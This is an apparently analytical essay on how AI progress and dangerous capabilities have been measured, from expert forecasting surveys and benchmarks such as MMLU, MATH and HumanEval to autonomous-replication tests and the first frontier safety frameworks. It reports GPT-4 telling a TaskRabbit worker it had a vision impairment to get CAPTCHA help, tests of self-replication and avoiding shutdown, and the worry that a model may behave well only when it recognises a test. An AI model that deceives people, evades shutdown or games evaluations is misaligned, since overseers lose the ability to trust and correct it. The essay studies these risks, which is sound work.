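|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Missed: still not done in 2020 |
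| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Missed |
| Beat professional testers at every Atari game | 2025 | Early: probably feasible in 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Early: done by 2023 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | Decades early: largely done by 2026 |

The judgments on Angry Birds and Atari come from *atari early*, a 2020 blog post. Its conclusion on Atari depends on the generous definition of feasible, because nobody had yet done the task exactly as the survey described it. The post also notes that the organizers of an Angry Birds AI contest cited the survey's forecast as pressure to do better, so listing a task may have encouraged some people to work on it.

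The forecast for mathematics, 2059, was by far the largest error. By late 2026 AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The survey also required the system to come up with the theorems, so a strict judge might not count the task as fully done, but 2059 was still far too late.

For judging risk, which tasks came early and which came late matters more than how many were done. Text, code and mathematics are much closer to persuasion, hacking and AI research than Angry Birds and laundry are. Someone who checked only the number of tasks done in 2023 would have concluded that AI was roughly on schedule, even though it was ahead in the areas most relevant to risk. A reader could have noticed this from the list, but only if they already knew which tasks to worry about.

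### A tracker and a report on misuse

In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, launched a public tracker of AI progress. It wanted to know which kinds of AI it had to start engaging with on "legal, political, and technical safety fronts". *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) collects 1,702 results on 134 metrics, most of them benchmarks, and sorts them under 58 broader problems.

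Eckersley and Nasser included dangerous abilities. One of their problems was finding security flaws in software, which they labeled both "safety" and "unsafe" because it was unclear whether automated bug-finding would help defenders or attackers more. Another was preventing an AI agent from making unlimited copies of itself. That problem only matters if agents can copy themselves, an ability laboratories later tested as part of autonomous replication and adaptation.

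Neither problem had a metric, nor did 32 others. Video games had 58 metrics, nearly all for individual Atari games. The eleven problems labeled as safety had five metrics between them, all measuring how well software detects pedestrians. Eckersley and Nasser had set out to collect results from the research literature, so the tracker reflected researchers' priorities. It was valuable because it listed the problems without metrics alongside the rest, so anyone could see what was missing. But the project was active only in 2017, and nobody added the missing metrics to it.

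Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, started from possible harms instead. Their report grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and considered how people might misuse AI that already existed or was plausible within five years. The digital threats they named included automated discovery of software flaws, more sophisticated automated hacking, and personalized scam messages. Political threats included targeted propaganda and faked videos. For physical attacks, their summary gives examples such as drones and hijacked self-driving cars, but does not mention biological weapons.

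They also explained why fairly modest abilities could be dangerous. A criminal can send the same crude message to millions of people, or research one victim and write something convincing, which works better but takes skilled labor. If AI can do the research and writing more cheaply than a human con artist, the criminal can send convincing messages to millions of people, even if the AI writes no better than the human.

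Some of the survey's harmless-sounding tasks could also be misused. One was to read text aloud so well that an expert listener could not tell the recording from a voice actor's. Respondents gave AI an even chance of doing this within nine years. Brundage and colleagues warned that speech synthesis would allow people to impersonate others. Respondents had in effect estimated when a tool for fraud would arrive, though the survey presented the task as a speech problem.

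Some of the people involved knew about the missing abilities. Allan Dafoe and Owain Evans co-wrote both the survey and the misuse report, and Peter Eckersley co-wrote the tracker and the misuse report. Differences in purpose therefore explain the omissions better than ignorance does, at least by 2017. The survey of progress needed tasks that machine learning researchers could forecast, while the misuse report needed plausible attacks.

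The misuse report by Brundage and colleagues did not include a test that would show when a system was close to being able to carry out the attacks it described. Its scenarios include ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of devices and a cleaning robot that assassinates a minister, though Brundage and colleagues say these are illustrations, not definitive forecasts. They also cautioned that researchers often study a task because it is tractable, so fast progress on popular tasks may be less significant than it looks. To show how quickly AI was improving, they reprinted the ImageNet graph from the EFF tracker, which had no results on hacking or persuasion.

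## From 2019, language models were judged by exams and code

Around 2019, most people began to judge AI progress by language models instead of systems that played games or recognized photographs. Researchers first gave the models short exercises in English, then multiple-choice exams, competition mathematics and small programs to write. Within a few years, the models scored well on most of these tests. They also turned out to be able to do things nobody had trained them to do, including programming.

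### From grammar exercises to professional exams

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine tests of English, most of them built from existing datasets. A system has to decide, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers wanted to reward general knowledge of language over tricks that work on a single task, so they averaged the nine results into one score.

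By July 2019 the best system had passed the average non-expert human score on GLUE. GLUE also had a separate set of sentence pairs that tested logic and other specific difficulties. On those, models scored 0.42 and people 0.80, on a scale where guessing gives zero, so models were still far behind people on some of the skills the main score was supposed to represent.

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced GLUE, keeping its two hardest tasks and adding six chosen from about 30 proposals. Each task had to be too hard for current systems, solvable by most college-educated English speakers, and easy to score automatically. The benchmark excluded tasks that need specialist knowledge, such as reading medical notes or scientific papers. This made the comparison with ordinary people fair, but it left out the kind of knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. The paper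 predicted that the gap between models and people would be hard to close, but models closed it in about a year. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) observes that the field had nonetheless come to treat this family of tests as a general marker of progress.

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of specialist knowledge. Models had by then been trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but many tests still covered things almost every child can do. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Many of the questions come from free practice material for exams such as the American medical licensing test. The score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 25%.

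The same lead researchers then looked for a test that models would not solve just by getting larger. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. A program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and gives no credit for the working. The researchers calculated that if scores kept rising with model size on the same trend, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the numbers it learns in training) to score 40%. The largest model they tested had 175 billion, which is less than 10^12.

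| Test | Early score | Human score | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 66.5 | 87.1 | 88.4 in July 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | 71.5 | 89.8 | About human level in 2020 |
| MMLU | 43.9% (GPT-3) | 34.5% for online workers, about 90% for experts | 67.5% in June 2022 |
| MATH | 6.9% | 40% to 90% for six university students | 50.3% in June 2022, 69.6% in June 2023 |

### GPT-3 could learn from examples and write code

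OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, only to predict the next piece of text. Earlier systems usually needed further training on thousands of examples of a task to do it well. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 could often do a new task when given 10 to 100 examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters.

Earlier work had found a weak form of this ability in GPT-2, and Brown and colleagues expected it to grow with model size. But researchers normally trained a model further on each GLUE or SuperGLUE task before testing it, so those scores did not measure how well it learned from a prompt. Brown and colleagues had to make up new tests. In one, they defined an invented word, "Gigamuru", and GPT-3 used it correctly in a sentence. In another, GPT-3 got 80% of three-digit additions right, while a model with 13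 billion parameters got fewer than 10%. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems, so memorization explains little of GPT-3's score.

One experiment in the GPT-3 paper was directly relevant to misuse. About 80 Americans read short news articles, some by journalists and some by GPT-3, and judged who had written each one. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, compared with 86% for articles by a deliberately bad model. Brundage and colleagues had warned two years earlier that AI could make convincing text cheap to produce. The experiment supports that warning, though it did not test whether the articles persuaded readers.

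Programming was a clearer case of an unplanned ability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3 could write simple Python programs from a description, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to. OpenAI then trained models called Codex on 159 gigabytes of public code, and a version of Codex powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot.

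Chen and colleagues built HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, to measure Codex. They wrote the problems by hand because public code already contains solutions to many published exercises. Older scoring methods compared a program's text with a reference solution and often rated a wrong program above a right one. HumanEval instead runs each program through an average of 7.7 automated tests.

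The score, called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes. If a model writes *n* programs for a problem and *c* of them pass, then pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 2 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 78%. The benchmark averages pass@k over all problems.

With one attempt per problem, GPT-3 solved 0% and Codex solved 28.8%. GPT-3's zero shows that a test can be too hard to register an ability, since the model could already write simpler programs. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. This higher figure is more relevant to some kinds of misuse, because a hacker who can see whether an attack has worked needs only one success.

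### Did abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called these surprises emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Several of its examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers, ranging from arithmetic to answering questions in Persian. Because nobody knew which ability would appear next, it was sensible to collect far more tasks than one team would have thought of. Some of the tests require an exact answer, and others a choice from a list.

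On the BIG-bench arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored near zero until training used about 2 × 10^22 calculations, then improved sharply. On MMLU, models with up to 13 billion parameters did no better than guessing. GPT-3 failed at every size on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested a change, but Google's PaLM, a larger model without that change, later beat chance. Wei and colleagues pointed out that risks such as inadvertent deception and harmful content could emerge in the same way.

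In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right independently. If its accuracy per digit rises from 50% to 70% and then to 90%, its chance of getting the whole answer right goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Steady progress on digits therefore looks like a late surge on a test that counts only complete answers. Quanta Magazine reports that when the researchers scored addition by how many digits were right, models improved gradually with size.

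Wei and colleagues had already seen that on six BIG-bench tasks, models gave the right answer a steadily higher probability while their scores stayed flat. But they doubted that the lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on MMLU by measuring the probability models gave to the correct option, and still found a jump. The jump came when the model's error at predicting text during training fell below a certain level.

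*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, which seems right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that averaging easy and hard questions into one score can also create an apparent threshold, even when progress on each group is smoother.

The debate affected how people thought about risk. In an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer suggested that the finding could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable abilities in larger models. That goes too far, because many harms are all-or-nothing. Malware with one broken step may do no damage, so smooth progress in the underlying ability can still produce a sudden change in what criminals can do. A finer measure gives warning only if someone is already using it on the right ability. Even then, Wei and colleagues could not use theirs to predict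 how large a model would have to be before its score rose. Programming was more predictable, as Codex's HumanEval results improved smoothly with model size.

### Forecasters were surprised anyway

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who had helped create MMLU and MATH, organized a forecasting contest on four benchmarks. About 60 to 70 people on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores AI models would reach by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

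| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognizing actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range that forecasters had considered 90% likely. Progress was slower than expected only on the last benchmark, which measures how well a system withstands deliberate attempts to fool it. Steinhardt found this combination somewhat worrying.

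The contest had weaknesses. The prize for each benchmark was only $5,000 over four years, and the platform limited how much uncertainty people could express. Google also announced the MATH result on the day the forecasts came due, so a short delay would have made them look much better. But Steinhardt had paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, for a separate MATH forecast without those limits, and the 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt was surprised too, because the contestants' forecast of 52% by 2025 had seemed high to him.

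MATH itself worked well, since it left plenty of room for improvement and registered the progress when it came. But forecasters had only a few low scores to extrapolate from. Google's Minerva, the model that set the new record, had 540 billion parameters, far fewer than 10^35. It had extra training on mathematical text and wrote out its reasoning before answering.

The first of these was partly foreseeable from the original MATH results, in which a GPT-2 model with extra mathematical training scored 6.9% and GPT-3, more than 100 times larger, scored 5.2%. The second was harder to foresee, because in 2021 writing out the steps had made models' answers worse. Wei and colleagues found that it began to help only at around 100 billion parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues had said, though, that large gains on MATH would need new methods as well as larger models.

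Forecasts improved somewhat the following year. The 2023 MATH score was close to the middle of Steinhardt's forecast and within Hypermind's range, but Hypermind's forecasters again underestimated the MMLU score by a wide margin.

By 2026 these tests were of little use for comparing the best models, and researchers had moved on to harder ones. *MathNet* (2026) collects 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries. In its April 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% and GPT-5 69.3%. MathNet will probably not stay difficult for long, given how far AI advanced in mathematics later that year.

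### What an exam score could reveal about risk

MMLU was the most informative of the exams because it measured the breadth of a single model's knowledge. GPT-3 scored 69% on US foreign policy but 26% on college chemistry, about the same as guessing. Someone worried about chemical weapons could reasonably have taken the chemistry score as a sign that GPT-3 would not be much help. A high score would have been harder to interpret, because a model can know facts without being able to use them. For example, GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

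High scores were still some indirect evidence about untested abilities, since results on different benchmarks tend to rise together. But in all of these tests, the model answers self-contained questions. Breaking into a company's network, by contrast, requires searching for information, using tools, noticing mistakes and changing the plan, possibly for days. Chen and colleagues found that Codex struggled with descriptions of long chains of operations, which suggested a weakness in longer tasks. Researchers did not yet have good tests of AI agents, which are systems that act over many steps.

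Steinhardt's contest also ruled out tools such as calculators on MATH, so the official record in mid-2023 was 69.6%. Soon afterwards, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could write and run code, a setup closer to how a criminal would use the model.

Researchers measured some harms directly. Wei and colleagues summarize findings on how gender bias, toxic language, memorization of training data and repetition of common falsehoods change with model size, but none on hacking or weapons. HumanEval came closest to testing hacking and AI research skills, because people do much of both by writing code, but some of its problems were no harder than a simple job-interview question.

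## In 2023, laboratories began testing for dangerous capabilities

The people who built the Atari benchmark and the language exams had mostly looked for tasks that existing systems could partly do and that a program could score. In 2023, AI companies and a few outside researchers began choosing some tests by starting from a harm they feared, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and working out what a model would need to be able to do to cause it. By May 2024, three leading companies had written such abilities into their safety policies.

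### Working back from a harm

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) argued for the new rule. The 21 researchers who wrote it came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. Five of them, including Allan Dafoe and Shahar Avin, had also worked on the 2018 misuse report, which described attacks but offered no tests for them.

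Very few existing tests covered extreme harm, which Shevlane and colleagues defined as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe disruption of the social and political order. They thought this gap had become dangerous because models kept gaining abilities that their developers had neither intended nor predicted, so a company could accidentally train a model that was good at hacking. They listed nine capabilities to test for.

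| Capability | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offense | Find security flaws, exploit them and avoid detection |
| Deception | Tell believable lies, keep track of what to hide, pass as human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | Plan how to gain influence among many competing actors |
| Weapons acquisition | Get hold of existing weapons or help build new ones |
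| Long-horizon planning | Carry out plans with many dependent steps and adapt them to obstacles |
| AI development | Build new AI systems, or speed up people who build dangerous ones |
| Situational awareness | Know that it is a model, and whether it is in training, testing or use |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of its surroundings, earn money and use it to run many other AI systems |

Many of these capabilities were already on Bostrom's 2014 list, but a model now counted as dangerous if it could give significant help with a weapon, even if it couldn't outdo the rest of civilization. Shevlane and colleagues left out generally useful abilities such as browsing the web, even though an attacker would need them. This distinction is hard to apply consistently, since long-horizon planning, which they included, is about as generally useful as browsing.

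They also wanted tests of propensity, but expected those to be harder to build because a model has to behave well in a huge range of situations, and one that recognizes a test might behave well only during the test. In the meantime, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities are enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Under that assumption, a company can judge the danger from capabilities alone, which is largely what the first safety frameworks did.

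A test built around a severe harm can easily be too hard for current models to show any progress. Shevlane and colleagues therefore asked for tests covering a wide range of difficulty. They also warned that evaluators would miss some routes to harm, and that a model can have abilities nobody has noticed yet. For example, researchers had worked with GPT-3 for many months before they showed how much better it did when it wrote out its reasoning.

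### The first tests of autonomy

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, more than 50 outside experts tested it, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). They included ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team, which later became the independent organization METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help.

GPT-4 could only produce text on its own, so ARC put it inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The researchers asked whether this program could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop if it ran on a rented server with a little money and paid access to a language model. They also tested it on parts of this task separately, such as installing an open-source language model on a new server, tricking a particular person with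 a phishing message, and hiring people online for small jobs.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. The result was preliminary because ARC could not train the model further for these tasks and did not have the version that OpenAI released. The released version could take in more text at once and was sometimes better at solving problems, and weaknesses in both areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgment would require testing the final model after training it further for these tasks.

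One episode became far better known than the overall result. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that ARC's fuller account shows a human suggesting and carrying out many of the steps. The episode is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 could run a scheme by itself, though it is decent evidence that it could come up with a plausible lie.

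Other experts tested GPT-4 on hacking and weapons. It could explain some security flaws in short programs but was bad at turning them into working attacks. In weapons research, it sometimes saved the testers several hours compared with a search engine, although its longer answers were often vague or wrong. The experts reported their impressions rather than scores that could be compared across models.

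Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, turned ARC's work into something closer to a benchmark. They named the cluster of abilities autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) and broke it into 12 tasks. The easier ones included searching files for a password and finding a company's employees online. The harder ones included writing a new language-model agent and carrying out a targeted phishing attack. They tested four agents, built on versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, once on each task.

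The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. *ARC Evals new report*, a post announcing the results, concludes that casual users of these models were highly unlikely to get close to ARA without further training. It also reports that the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version. OpenAI had not trained the model for ARA in the meantime, so ordinary product work had improved a dangerous ability.

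Kinniment and colleagues were much less confident about the next generation of models. They did not think their tests could rule out ARA in models trained with, say, 100 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), unless someone also tested those models partway through training. Their results were also noisy because they used a single run per task, and an agent that can do a task one time in ten would probably fail that run.

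The 2023 results help explain why nobody had tracked ARA before. The best model of early 2023 failed even with help from specialists, so GPT-3 would almost certainly have scored zero on the same test in 2020. The explanation is less clear for weapons and hacking, because GPT-4 was already somewhat useful for both, and earlier models may have been slightly useful.

Scores on full ARA tasks stayed very low for a while. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that OpenAI's next major model scored 0% over 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps. Scores that count only complete success hide this kind of progress, as they did with arithmetic.

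The breadth of the term has also caused confusion. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, cites later work as confirming that 11 of 32 systems had the ability Kinniment and colleagues tested. That work, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), studied self-replication, which it links to only three of the 12 ARA tasks. A system that can copy itself may still be unable to pay for the computers it runs on.

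### Why companies turned the tests into policy

ARC Evals also proposed that companies move from general statements about caution to specific commitments, made in advance, about what they would do if a test showed danger. It called such a commitment a responsible scaling policy, where "scaling" means making models more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that a good policy specifies which capabilities would be too dangerous under current protections, how the company will test for them, when it will pause, and how outsiders can check that it follows the policy.

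The proposal was meant to appeal both to people who wanted to halt AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops when dangerous abilities appear and continues otherwise. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an essay from October 2023, uses the same argument against campaigners for a pause and criticizes their demands as too vague. The argument depends on accurate tests, and METR said it was not certain that anyone could build tests that reliably gave early warning without constant false alarms. It also expected voluntary policies not to be enough and did not want them to replace regulation.

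Laboratories also began testing because models were improving. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) judged that its model at the time, Claude 2, did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Claude 2 sometimes gave weapons-related information that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to be much use. Anthropic saw a real risk that the next generation of models would be dangerous.

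In July 2023, several companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to test their models for self-replication. Before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, the British government called for "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic said in its reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, that it had published its policy partly because it wanted all leading developers to adopt one. OpenAI (2023) described the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published that December, as one way of meeting its July commitments.

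Google DeepMind announced its framework on May 17, 2024, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss it at a summit in Seoul the following week. Sixteen companies there agreed to test their models for severe risks and take measures against those risks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies.

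The summits probably had more influence on when companies published their frameworks than on which capabilities they chose to track. ARC Evals had a large influence on that choice. It advised Anthropic on its ARA tests, and Google thanked it for its expertise. All three frameworks included ARA, which this small group had named and first tested. There were good reasons to worry about ARA, but the interests of a few people helped decide what a whole field measured, as they had with chess.

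### The first three frameworks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the same basic method as the other two. The company identifies the main ways a model could cause harm in a high-risk area, then sets a threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. The table compares the first version of each framework. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

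| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracked | Catastrophic misuse, starting with biological weapons; ARA | Cybersecurity; CBRN; persuasion; model autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; machine-learning R&D |
| Example of a threshold | The model passes at least half of a set of tasks that are simpler steps toward ARA | The model's content is as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | The model could greatly accelerate research at a leading laboratory, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress |
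| When to test | After every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | After any increase of more than twofold, or a major breakthrough | Aim: after every sixfold increase, and every three months of further training |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Do not release above "medium" risk; do not develop further above "high" | Put release or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests |

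The frameworks sound alike but treat the same ability differently. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that could rent a server and complete a small paid job online posed only a "medium" autonomy risk, so the company could release it. One way for a model to reach the top level, "critical", was to be able to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild". Google set its only autonomy threshold at the ability to rent hardware and sustain extra copies. Anthropic required stronger security when a model showed early signs of replication in a laboratory, and left replication in the real world for a higher level that it had only sketched.

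The companies also had different dangers in mind. Google defined autonomy risk as misuse by people and left AI systems acting against humans to future versions of its framework. Anthropic wrote that a model able to replicate itself could cause a catastrophe even if nobody meant to misuse it. All three named automated AI R&D, but Anthropic mentioned it only as a guess at what a later level might include. OpenAI warned that a model able to do AI research fully autonomously could set off an intelligence explosion, the possibility Good had described in 1965.

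The frameworks left out some of the nine capabilities on Shevlane and colleagues' list. None had a threshold for political strategy or situational awareness, and planning appeared only as part of other abilities. Only OpenAI set a threshold for persuasion, and it counted deception tests in that category.

Google seems to have left persuasion out because it judged other areas more likely to be dangerous. It said that its early research pointed to the four areas it chose as the most likely sources of risk. Difficulty of measurement does not fully explain the omission. A year earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had reported that Google DeepMind was already testing manipulation with a game in which a model tries to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. The game measures only a small part of manipulation, but the ARA tasks were partial as well. From 2024, both autonomy and persuasion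 moved to different places in the companies' frameworks.

### How Anthropic's ARA threshold worked

Anthropic's ARA threshold was the most specific of the early ones. It was part of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASL), modeled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2 was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or passed at least half of the ARA tasks.

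Anthropic listed five sample tasks, each meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. They included adding an administrator's page to a piece of web software, and retraining an open-source model to insult anyone who asked when its birthday was. Other tasks involved hacking into deliberately vulnerable machines. Testers could spend roughly $1,000 on each attempt, about the cost of an expert's working day. They had to use the best methods they knew for drawing out the model's abilities, including further training to make it less likely to refuse.

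A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected that further work could easily turn an occasional success into a reliable one. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of passing a task. If it has the same success rate on all five tasks and the results are independent, it has a 77% chance of passing at least three, the threshold. At a 2% success rate, that chance is about 5%. The rule was therefore far more sensitive than allowing one attempt per task.

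Anthropic also aimed to design tests that a model would trigger while its effective compute was still about one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model that just missed the threshold could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test, which would still leave a factor of 1.5 before it became dangerous. Google planned the same sixfold buffer but would wait for a sixfold increase between tests, so in the worst case it had no margin.

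These margins offered little reassurance because nobody knew how large they should be. To set one, a company has to predict how much more training would take a model from passing a simple task to being dangerous, and researchers had been unable to make such predictions even for ordinary benchmarks. The sample tasks were also proxies. Adding a page to web software is a useful skill for an agent, but researchers could only guess how much closer it brought the agent to surviving on its own. Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them substantially.

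### Vague thresholds and self-graded tests

Critics said early on that the thresholds were too vague. Apart from Anthropic's ARA tasks, most depended on words such as "significantly" or "meaningfully", so two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI gave a few figures, such as cutting the time a hacker needs for key tasks by more than half, but did not specify which tests would establish them. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Google's version.

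*Responsible Scaling*, in which the think tank IAPS compared British government guidance with Anthropic's policy, suggested defining the levels by numerical risk. A company might, for example, place a model at ASL-4 if its yearly risk before safeguards exceeded 1 in 10,000, and at ASL-3 if it exceeded 1 in 1,000,000. This would show how much danger the company was willing to accept, which none of the frameworks did. But it would not improve the company's tests, and someone would still have to estimate the risk. In the 2025 hacking pilot by Murray and colleagues, estimates varied widely even for one step of one attack.

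The companies largely conceded the point and said it was too early to be precise. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and Google called its framework "exploratory". Anthropic compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define each new level before training models that reached the one below. This was a reasonable answer in 2023, because nobody had seen a model at the higher levels and a precise threshold based on the wrong task could have been worse than a vague one.

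They had a weaker answer to the objection that each company graded itself. Anthropic promised to publish test results where possible, to appoint an officer who would report to the board every quarter, and to require board approval for changes to the policy. These promises were easier to check than the thresholds, but Anthropic did most of the checking itself.

OpenAI went further on paper, promising that independent outsiders would audit its tests, but its own safety advisers, executives or board would decide when. Its executives also decided whether a model was safe to release, though the board could overrule them. Google said only that it would explore how to involve outside parties.

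Self-grading matters most when a threshold is vague, because a company then has room to decide that its model falls short and a financial reason to do so. Anthropic later acknowledged that costly safeguards had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis of the version that dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, who wrote the analysis, welcomed the candor but objected that Anthropic would still "effectively be grading its own homework".

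## How surveys changed after 2022, and how test results move risk estimates

While companies were writing their first safety frameworks, surveys of experts also began to cover more of the abilities that worried people. A large survey in 2023 added tasks from AI research, and later panels forecast scores on tests of coding, hacking and autonomous work. In 2023 experts' forecast dates for human-level AI moved much earlier, but their median estimate of the chance that it would end in disaster did not change. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, then asked more directly which test results would change people's minds about risk.

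### New tasks and earlier dates

AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022, with 738 respondents and the same 32 tasks, and again in fall 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses to the 2023 survey, which drew on six publication venues instead of two. About 250 people answered each task question, compared with a few dozen in 2016.

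The 2023 survey kept all the old tasks, including any that AI could arguably already do, and added seven. Three of the new tasks were in AI research: downloading an open-source language model and training it further, replicating a high-quality machine learning paper, and researching and writing one. Others included building a payment processing site from scratch, wiring a new house, and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Of these, the payment site is the closest to security work because it has to keep thieves out, but the AI system only has to build it.

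The research tasks made the surveys more useful to anyone worried about automated AI R&D. In 2016 the only question on that subject was when machines could replace AI researchers altogether. Tracking that milestone alone would give no warning until the whole job could be automated. In 2023 respondents gave AI at least an even chance of fine-tuning a language model by 2028, replicating a paper within 12 years and writing one within 19. They expected famous open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, to take the longest, 27 years.

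| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later. The average task forecast moved by only one year, while the forecast for HLMI moved by 13 years and the one for full automation of labor by 48. Changes in the task forecasts therefore explain little of the change in the HLMI and full automation forecasts. In the 2019 follow-up survey, by contrast, one task date moved a lot and the HLMI date hardly moved. My best guess is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 impressed respondents as general systems, and that a list of separate tasks does not capture this generality well.

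The 13-year shift seems to be real. Grace and colleagues found that adding venues did not notably change the answers. Wording still mattered a lot. Respondents who named a year put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. But the organizers weighted the two versions equally, and even 34 years is shorter than the 2022 survey's combined forecast of 37 years.

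### Risk estimates did not follow the dates

The 5% could stay the same even as people expected HLMI sooner, because the question, as in 2016, assumed that HLMI would arrive. But earlier dates still raise the risk within any fixed period. Multiplying a 50% chance of HLMI by 5% gives a 2.5% chance that HLMI arrives and turns out extremely badly. That figure applies to the period up to 2060 on the 2022 dates, and up to 2047 on the 2023 dates. The calculation is crude, but it shows that the 5% alone doesn't reflect the effect of the new dates.

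An earlier date might also have made respondents more pessimistic, because it leaves less time to prepare. The median doesn't show this, but it can miss such a shift, because people tend to answer in round numbers and many would have to change their answers before it moved from 5% to 10%.

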